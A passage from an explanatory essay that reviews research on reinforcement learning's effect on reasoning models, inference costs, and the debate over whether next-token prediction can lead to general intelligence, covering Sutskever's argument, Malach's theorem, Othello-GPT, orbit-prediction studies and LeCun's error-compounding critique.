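Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that money is often better spent on extra inference, but questions Ord's figure of 10,000, which he read from a few dots on a chart with unnumbered axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and methods have probably improved since. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

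A change like that would greatly alter Ord's calculation. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases, so a factor of 10,000 becomes 100 and a factor of a million becomes 1,000. But the evidence for the steeper slope comes from much smaller runs. By Ord's count, xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, which would complete ScaleRL's 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour, ignoring differences between chips. Ord's estimate is good evidence that early reinforcement learning was inefficient, but because it depends on the slope, it is a weak basis for predicting what companies can afford.

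### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's occasional successes more frequent, the base model's existing abilities limit how much the training can improve it. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

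Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is five times better with a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it before 16 attempts.

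Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, the largest base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a small set of exam problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make models more reliable but don't give them new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts.

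A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass the tests.

Smaller studies support them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But the study also found that 2,000 further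 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported that it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

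A lower score over many attempts also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model solves a problem once in eight practice attempts, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make rare solutions rarer. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the paper's model improved its single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

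Researchers then trained the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight. With no successes to reinforce, training could only make the failed attempts less likely. On difficult tests, the model's pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the base model's. Even ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though more problems went from solved to unsolved. This is strong evidence that the narrowing comes partly from which problems developers keep training on.

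Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves on one test and increase it on another. After training on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved fewer problems on the 2024 AIME than the base model did when each had 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model seldom solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The trained model used fewer distinct methods per question than the base model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

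Those methods may not have been new. If the base model used a method 5% of the time, it would have a 44% chance of not using it in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, reinforcement learning can raise or lower the score over many attempts just by changing how often the AI uses strategies it already has.

The same problem affects *KARL* (2026), which reports that two attempts by a trained agent beat sixteen by its base model, GLM 4.5 Air. That is a large practical improvement, but the base model might still catch up after several hundred attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from small models trained to play chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes did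 the same for correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, and may add new behaviour on problems at the edge of the base model's ability. The BoxNet and chess puzzle results are consistent with this.

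For long jobs, the distinction between learning new skills and becoming more reliable at existing ones matters less. Suppose a job has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would finish the job about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model finishes 35% of the time. It can now do a job that was out of reach before, even though it has learned no new step. Epoch AI writes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of extra inference would have made possible.

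### The price of longer reasoning

A company pays for training once and can spread that cost across all its users, but it pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought. In one example, the chains were about thirty times longer, so each answer would cost about thirty times as much to serve.

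Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. They fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, chips get cheaper, and newer models often reason more concisely.

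At that rate, a result that now costs a hundred times the usual amount would cost the usual amount in two to three years. Epoch AI cautions that models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the trend may overstate the savings in real use. There may also be a size below which no model can be a good general agent.

Falling prices don't help a customer who wants the best possible result today. Ord also studied the cost of running leading models on METR's tasks, but he included only models that were the best available when they came out. His figures therefore describe the price of the newest results, while Epoch AI's describe the price of older ones. The newest results can stay expensive even as older ones get cheaper, because harder tasks usually take more steps.

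Developers can also train directly for shorter reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model that was penalized during training for reasoning too long. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by reasoning longer. Meta also reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's scores on the training problems, both with a single attempt and over 16 attempts, and that its scores also rose steadily on problems it hadn't seen.

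### Had scaling slowed?

The gains from reasoning models refute the claim that AI progress as a whole stalled in 2024. They are also good evidence that pretraining alone, at the scale companies were willing to pay for, couldn't keep up the earlier pace. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining stalled and that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over from late 2024. The flat stretch in OpenAI's published losses fits his account up to late 2025, but their fall in 2026 shows that pretraining could still improve.

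The results of reinforcement learning still depend on pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which changing the mix of pretraining text changed which behaviours reinforcement learning later strengthened. Shen and colleagues measured how pretraining affects reinforcement learning in chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with lower loss after pretraining did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern, and longer pretraining also made it improve faster during reinforcement learning.

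For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use on reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew, so pretraining gave diminishing returns when measured by puzzles solved in one attempt. But when the larger models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning hardly helped, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over.

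Marcus suspected that reasoning models might do well only where companies can check answers automatically. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but its effect elsewhere depended on the test and the base model. Training on the same 48,000 problems shifted the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many other tasks. Companies now train on many kinds of task, which should reduce the problem, but they need a reliable way to grade each kind.

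## The case that predicting the next token is enough

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to state the question of whether next-token prediction can lead to general intelligence. After this training, a system still writes one token at a time, but whether it is still a next-token predictor depends on how the term is defined.

### Three meanings of next-token prediction

People use "next-token prediction" for three different things:

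- A training objective: training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in existing text.
- A way of producing output: the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.
- A finished product, as when someone calls ChatGPT a next-token predictor.

All three descriptions fit a base model. The 2024 New Atlantis essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* points out that they don't all fit ChatGPT, the product that made people say language models only predict the next word. OpenAI had trained it further on human ratings of its answers, so its probabilities no longer matched the statistics of web text. Reasoning models depart even more from those statistics, because their training rewards correct answers whether or not anyone has ever written them down. The further training can also make a model worse at some tasks. According to the essay,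 GPT-4's base model scored 90% on an economics exam for American high-school students and the version trained on human ratings scored 77%, although the two did about equally well across a wide range of benchmarks.

Writing one token at a time doesn't by itself restrict what a system can write. The probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(text) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

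Any way of producing text, however clever, therefore has a token-by-token equivalent. This includes a brilliant mathematician typing out a proof. Real limits could come from how much computation a system can do before each token, or from mistakes it can't take back, which the next section covers.

The rest of the dispute is about whether training a model to predict existing text better and better must also make it intelligent.

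### Sutskever's argument

The best-known argument that it does comes from Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time. He made it in March 2023 in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and again in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) contains a transcript of the first. Put together, the argument has five steps:

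1. Text is a projection of the world. People write what they write because of things that happened and because of what they think, feel and want.
2. The statistical patterns in text therefore come from patterns in the world and in people.
3. A model can predict text really well only if it represents the process that produced the text.
4. The more accurate the predictions, the more detailed this representation.
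5. A detailed enough representation lets the model work out things that nobody has written.

Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. To do this reliably in unfamiliar novels, the model would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

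The example also shows how little the objective rewards solving the case. Suppose there are six suspects. A model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of 1.79 on the name, and a model that has solved the case and assigns the culprit a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference lowers the average loss by 0.000017, which would be too small to see on any chart. A model can also get part of this gain without solving the case. It can learn that the most obvious suspect is usually innocent, or it may have seen a review that reveals the ending.

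So step 3 is the one to examine. It's plausible for a model that predicts as well as possible, but a model that only predicts better than the last one may have lowered its loss in some other way, and we can't tell from the loss whether it did.

### Can a predictor outdo the people it learned from?

Patel suggested that a system trained to predict human text could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask the model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. He argued that even if no such person existed, a model that had learned how thoughts and feelings produce behaviour could extrapolate from ordinary people, though only "to a pretty decent degree". This argument depends on the model extrapolating correctly beyond its data, which is the point in dispute.

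AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* has a better argument, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI. In the example, doctors are recording cases of a new disease that none of them understands. One writes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. The doctor only had to write down what happened, but a model that has read only as far as the cough has to predict the fever. To do better than guessing that coughs and fevers go together, the model would need something like a theory of the disease. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than writing it, and the doctors' understanding doesn't limit the model's.

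This works for text that records what happened in the world, but less well for text in which people reason, because the most accurate prediction of their reasoning includes their mistakes. If a page shows a weak student's homework, a perfect predictor continues it with a weak student's answers. The model might be able to do better, but something else would have to bring that ability out. Sutskever made a similar point to Huang, saying that the model learns about the world through prediction and that later training teaches it how people want it to behave.

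He also stopped short of saying that prediction would be enough. He told Patel that the approach would go "really, really far", but that AGI would quite likely not take exactly this form. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, they discussed why people generalise better than models.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever often puts the argument in terms of compression, which is the same problem as prediction. Better predictions make smaller files, as the figures for OpenAI's base models showed. A compressor can also be used to predict text. If it can store a passage in L bits, one can treat 2^−L as the probability it gives to that passage. If one continuation makes the file three bits shorter than another does, its implied probability is eight times as high.

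The first million digits of pi show why compression might lead to understanding. Each digit appears about a tenth of the time, so a compressor that uses only their frequencies needs 3.32 bits per digit, or about 415 kilobytes for the million. A program that calculates pi takes up less than one kilobyte, so compressing the digits best requires finding the process that produced them.

OpenAI found early evidence that something like this happens in practice. In 2017 its researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Angry and happy reviews continue differently, so tracking the mood helps predict the next character.

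But ordinary file compression also shrinks English text to less than half its size just by spotting repeated strings, and nobody thinks it understands the text. The link between compression and understanding is strongest for the best possible compressor, and training may not find it.

### The best predictor and the one that training finds

Ordinary training can fail badly on some texts. One example is a file in which each line has 100 random bits and then one more bit, which is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear in certain positions and 0 otherwise. The positions are the same on every line but aren't marked in the file. Anyone who knew them could use this simple rule to predict the last bit every time. This is the parity problem, and *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites proofs that in some settings the usual training methods need about 2ⁿ steps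 to solve it for n bits, or about 10³⁰ steps for 100 bits. A model would keep predicting the last bit no better than chance.

Human language is more learnable than this, since the loss on it falls smoothly as models grow. But a real model's loss on it still stays above the irreducible loss.

A low loss also doesn't show how well a model predicts text unlike the text used to measure it. Two models can predict ordinary text equally well and still make completely different predictions about a situation that never came up in it. Sutskever's argument assumes that the model has learned the process behind the text, because only then would its predictions be accurate in new situations.

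### Malach's theorem

Malach, then at Harvard, used parity to show how much the content of the training text matters. He proved that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as its training text includes the intermediate steps.

His predictor is linear. It scores every possible next token by adding up fixed weights for the tokens at each earlier position, then picks the token with the highest score. Such a predictor can't determine whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1, because no choice of weights works for all four combinations. But it can if it writes one extra token, c, before answering. It sets c to 1 if a + b is at least 1.5, which means that both bits are 1, and to 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 0.5. That sum is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

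The general proof extends this trick to any program that runs in a reasonable time. Every such program has an equivalent circuit made of small units like the two above, each of which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. The number of units grows only as a polynomial in the program's running time. The predictor writes each unit's output as a token, in order, and the last token is the answer.

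Learning is easy because the training text contains the right value at every step. Predicting each token is then a separate linear problem, and efficient methods for solving those have existed for decades. To keep the probability of an error anywhere in a chain of T tokens to at most ε, it is enough to keep the probability of an error at each token to at most ε/T. Longer chains therefore need more examples, but not impossibly many.

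Learning parity takes an astronomical number of steps when the text shows only the n bits and the answer, but it becomes feasible when the text also includes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its length complexity. A more powerful predictor may need fewer of them, but training it takes more computation.

He also tested the idea on real networks. One was a fairly simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate tokens to each other. It learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from examples that showed every step, and it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. A linear model trained on simple children's stories wrote passages that were often grammatical, though GPT-4 rated their plots 5.2 out of 10.

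*Position* (2025) derives the same theorem from the more general property that efficiently computable functions break down into simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few inputs. It conjectures that this is why chains of thought help language models.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover internet text

Malach proves that a suitable set of training texts exists for every efficiently computable function. Producing that set requires a machine that already calculates the function and writes out each step. If the function is "do what a generally intelligent person would do", that machine is the one developers are trying to build.

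The steps must also be free of errors, and each must follow from the tokens before it. Most web text doesn't meet these conditions. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a doctor's note gives the diagnosis but seldom the reasoning. The theorem also fixes the length of the input, and the linear predictor has separate weights for each position, so it isn't guaranteed to handle problems longer than those it trained on.

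Malach writes that if some computer program could achieve AGI, then training simple next-token predictors could theoretically achieve it too, "given the appropriate data". This refutes the claim that next-token prediction can't produce intelligence even in principle, but it doesn't show how likely today's methods are to succeed.

Reinforcement learning partly supplies the missing steps, because the model writes its own and training favours those that led to correct answers. But the model then has to find a useful chain of steps by itself, and Malach's guarantee doesn't cover that.

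### A game board inside a model

Theory doesn't settle what real models learn, so researchers have looked inside them. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2023) by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Li's team generated about 20 million games of random legal moves, wrote each as a list of squares, and trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next move. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. Even so, more than 99.9% of the model's predicted moves were legal, including in games from a part of the game tree that the team had left out of the training data.

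To find out how, they trained probes, small separate networks that identify a particular fact from a model's internal values. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of about 2%. The researchers then changed the internal values so that a probe would read a disc as flipped. The model's predicted moves changed to those legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

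The second experiment matters more, since a probe alone might pick up information that the model never uses. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that training to predict moves led the model to keep track of the board, which is the kind of thing we would expect if Sutskever's third step is right. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the model was trained on millions of games, so the task is far harder for a model trained on web text.

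In 2024, a later study by a writer known as jylin04 and several colleagues found that an Othello model calculated the board using many separate rules of thumb instead of one general procedure. These rules could be accurate on ordinary games and still fail on unusual ones.

### Planning a rhyme

Critics often object that token-by-token systems can't plan, because they choose each word without knowing what comes after it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

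The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both nearly rhyme with "grab it", were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" but no longer rhymed.

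So the model had picked a word to aim for and built the line towards it. A system trained to predict one token at a time can learn to do this because later positions in a transformer can use the internal values from earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts those earlier values to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. Human poets also plan their rhymes, so a model that works out which rhyme is coming will predict the rest of the line better.

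The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the study can't show how much of the planning came from predicting text. Aiming for a word half a line ahead also takes far less planning than a long job does.

### Orbits without gravity

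The strongest experiment on the other side is in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a model that predicted orbits would also find the law of gravity, the step that took astronomy from Kepler to Newton. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Newton found the law that explained those shapes, and it also worked for problems that had nothing to do with planets.

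The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals, producing 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, learned to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumed each planet stayed where it was.

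Instead of probing the model, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs very few examples to work out the force on a planet. So they gave the model the correct force for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, trained it on these, and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's formula is

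F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include the distance at all. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies from the most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

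The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a light planet's orbit doesn't depend on its mass. The training data therefore gave the transformer no way to learn the planets' masses, which it needed to get the forces right. But the missing masses can't explain all of its errors. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers had rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter. In the larger test, they gave the model two correct forces from each new system. Another version used pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal the ratio of their masses, and it also led to a wrong formula.

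Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly included material about Newton. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test used only five solar systems and one form of question, so it is weak evidence of what the models could do with better instructions.

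### What the Othello models carried over

The same team tested models that they had trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the models on 100 labelled examples at a time. If a model relies on the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart. An otherwise identical transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had improved neither score.

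The models seemed to group together boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers had a model reconstruct the board, it often misplaced discs, but the board it produced had the same legal moves as the real one. A model trained on random legal moves has to identify which moves are currently legal, and these models had learned roughly that.

But the paper also has results that favour prediction. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned to predict moves got 95.6% right and the one that hadn't got 75.4%. The first transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board from predicting moves, though not a complete and orderly model of it. This is compatible with Li's findings, because a probe can find a board in a model's internal values even if the model doesn't rely on that board when it learns a new task.

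### Kepler or Newton

The orbit model may have failed for a more mundane reason, the way it encoded positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the model that Vafa's team had released. It represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which started out as unrelated symbols. The model had to learn from data that value 3,000 lies next to value 3,001, and it learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal representation. A model that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on them.

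Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that took in coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space, but adding random noise to the earlier positions during training fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and used probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside it:

| Positions the model could see | Fit of the probe for forces (Newton) | Fit of the probe for the shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
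|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A fit of 1 would mean the probe could read the quantity perfectly. The model computed forces when given two past positions, but when given a hundred it fitted an ellipse through them and continued along the curve.

So a transformer trained only to predict the next position can learn to represent gravitational force, and Vafa's result isn't evidence of a limit on all such models. The test was easier than Vafa's, though, because the simulation had one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on distance. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't check whether their models could use the forces for a new task.

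Their other finding is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's argument. Models given a hundred positions predicted better than those given two, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's deeper one, contrary to step 4.

A defender of Sutskever could answer that ellipses fully describe the world in that simulation. If the data had included comets that swing past large planets, ellipses would have failed, and a model would have needed something closer to Newton's law to keep lowering its loss. This is a fair reply, and the web is far more varied than a set of orbits. But the argument then depends on whether the text contains enough cases where the shallow description fails, and whether their effect on the loss, which was 0.000017 in the detective novel,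 is large enough for training to pick up.

### Brown's comparison with evolution

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended a broader version of the case in a debate with LeCun, according to The Decoder. Brown compared training with biological evolution. Evolution follows a very simple rule, favouring whatever leaves more offspring, and over a vast number of trials it produced eyes, brains and people. Reducing prediction error is also a simple rule, but its results need not be simple.

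The comparison with evolution is a good reply to the dismissal that a model "just predicts the next word", but it's a much weaker reason to expect general intelligence. Evolution also produced bacteria, which leave enormous numbers of offspring without any intelligence, and most lineages never came close to human abilities. A simple objective often has simple solutions, such as the ellipses that the orbit models fitted.

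Evolution also differs from pretraining in that its problems keep getting harder. When prey become faster, for example, predators have to become faster too. A text archive doesn't change in response to the model trained on it, and once the model reaches the irreducible loss, it can't learn anything more from the objective. Programs that learn by playing against themselves, such as AlphaZero, are closer to evolution in this respect than pretraining is. LeCun's own objection, which a later section examines, was that predicting tokens can't capture a continuous physical world.

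As more direct evidence, Brown said that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers had found circuits for mathematics inside them that nobody had programmed. Both are good reasons to reject the idea that the models only repeat what they have read. But the models that do well on such problems have usually had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics, so their success is better evidence of what the finished systems can do than of what next-token prediction alone can achieve.

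## The case that errors and shortcuts limit next-token prediction

The Decoder reports that in his debate with Brown, LeCun mainly criticized autoregressive generation, or writing one token at a time. He argues that small mistakes add up until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) claim that a model can train on perfectly correct answers and still never learn the one step that matters. People often confuse this argument with LeCun's.

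### LeCun's argument

LeCun told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he set out his reasoning. He pictures the correct answers as a tree, in which each branch is an acceptable next token. If every token has a probability e of leaving the tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

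(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. Sinha and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to long tasks. LeCun accepts that training can lower the error rate, but he says it can't eliminate the problem. He proposes making language models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The error rate is the same for every token.
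- Errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely.
- A model that has left the tree never gets back.

According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

The error rate varies between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and it gives these key tokens their own error rate. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have a rate of 0.01%. The answer is then correct 37% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

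But if 9% of tokens are always key, a 2,000-token answer has 180 of them and is correct only 14% of the time. Accuracy still decays exponentially with length, just more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this decay by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. They haven't measured this, and the assumption fits badly with their statement that the share of key tokens is stable.

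Dependence between errors can help or hurt a model. Suppose that 100-token answers contain one error each on average. If the errors are scattered at random, 37% of the answers have none, but if they come in bursts of ten, about 90% have none. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, likewise finds that the loss of reliability depends on how strongly an answer's tokens are correlated, which varies by task. But Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, which is worse than if errors were independent.

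Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that taking the most common answer from several attempts raised scores on a set of school arithmetic problems by 17.9 percentage points. This shows that unreliable attempts can be combined into a fairly reliable answer, but it doesn't refute LeCun's formula. Voting works if the correct attempts agree and the wrong ones don't, even if errors within each attempt compound exactly as he describes.

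### Recovering from mistakes

The assumption that models can't recover from errors matters most. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong at 1% of steps and, once wrong, gets back on track at 10% of steps. In the long run, it will be on track about 91% of the time (10/11). If it could never recover, that share would fall toward zero as the text got longer.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) noted in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model can't change text it has already written. This matters if the user wants the answer before the explanation. But a model that reasons first can write that an earlier line was wrong and continue from the correction, so the mistake does no harm if only the final answer counts.

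*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could recover from errors planted in their reasoning. Every model tested recovered to some extent, including Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which their developers hadn't advertised as reasoning models. On one set of math problems, these two recovered about as often as QwQ 32B Preview, which was built to reason.

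Models are worse at finding their own mistakes than someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but miss the same error in their own output. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small network correctly flagged 178 arithmetic errors from signs in a model's internal values. When the researchers prompted the model to recheck those steps, it fixed at most 21 of the errors.

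Outside checks, such as running a program's tests, can catch errors that the model doesn't detect. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems guided by such checks, a question that has to be settled by measurement.

Ord found that AI agents seem to have a constant chance of failing per minute, which partly supports LeCun, because agents can check and correct their work. But METR's time horizon grew sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the failure rate has fallen a great deal. LeCun's formula helps explain why longer jobs are harder, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on how long a job models can complete.

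*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that scaling still faces a practical limit because it reduces uncertainty too slowly to make models reliable enough for science. This argument depends on the resources needed to lower the error rate, so it could hold even if models recover from many of their mistakes.

### Training with the answer in view

Bachmann and Nagarajan question LeCun's assumption that training produces a model that is nearly always right about the next token. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing, but when someone uses the model, it has to predict from its own earlier output.

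To show how this can go wrong, they designed a task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central point. A small example has two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The model receives the six connections in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 8. It has to write the path 7, 5, 1, 8. The path is easy to find by working backwards from 8, because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5. Working forwards, the model has to choose between 3 and 5 at the first step, and the connections out of 7 don't show which arm contains the goal.

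Teacher forcing lets the model avoid most of this work. When it learns to predict the 1, the 5 is already in its input, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 5. The same rule gives the 8 after the 1. The model can therefore predict everything after the first choice without learning to find the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

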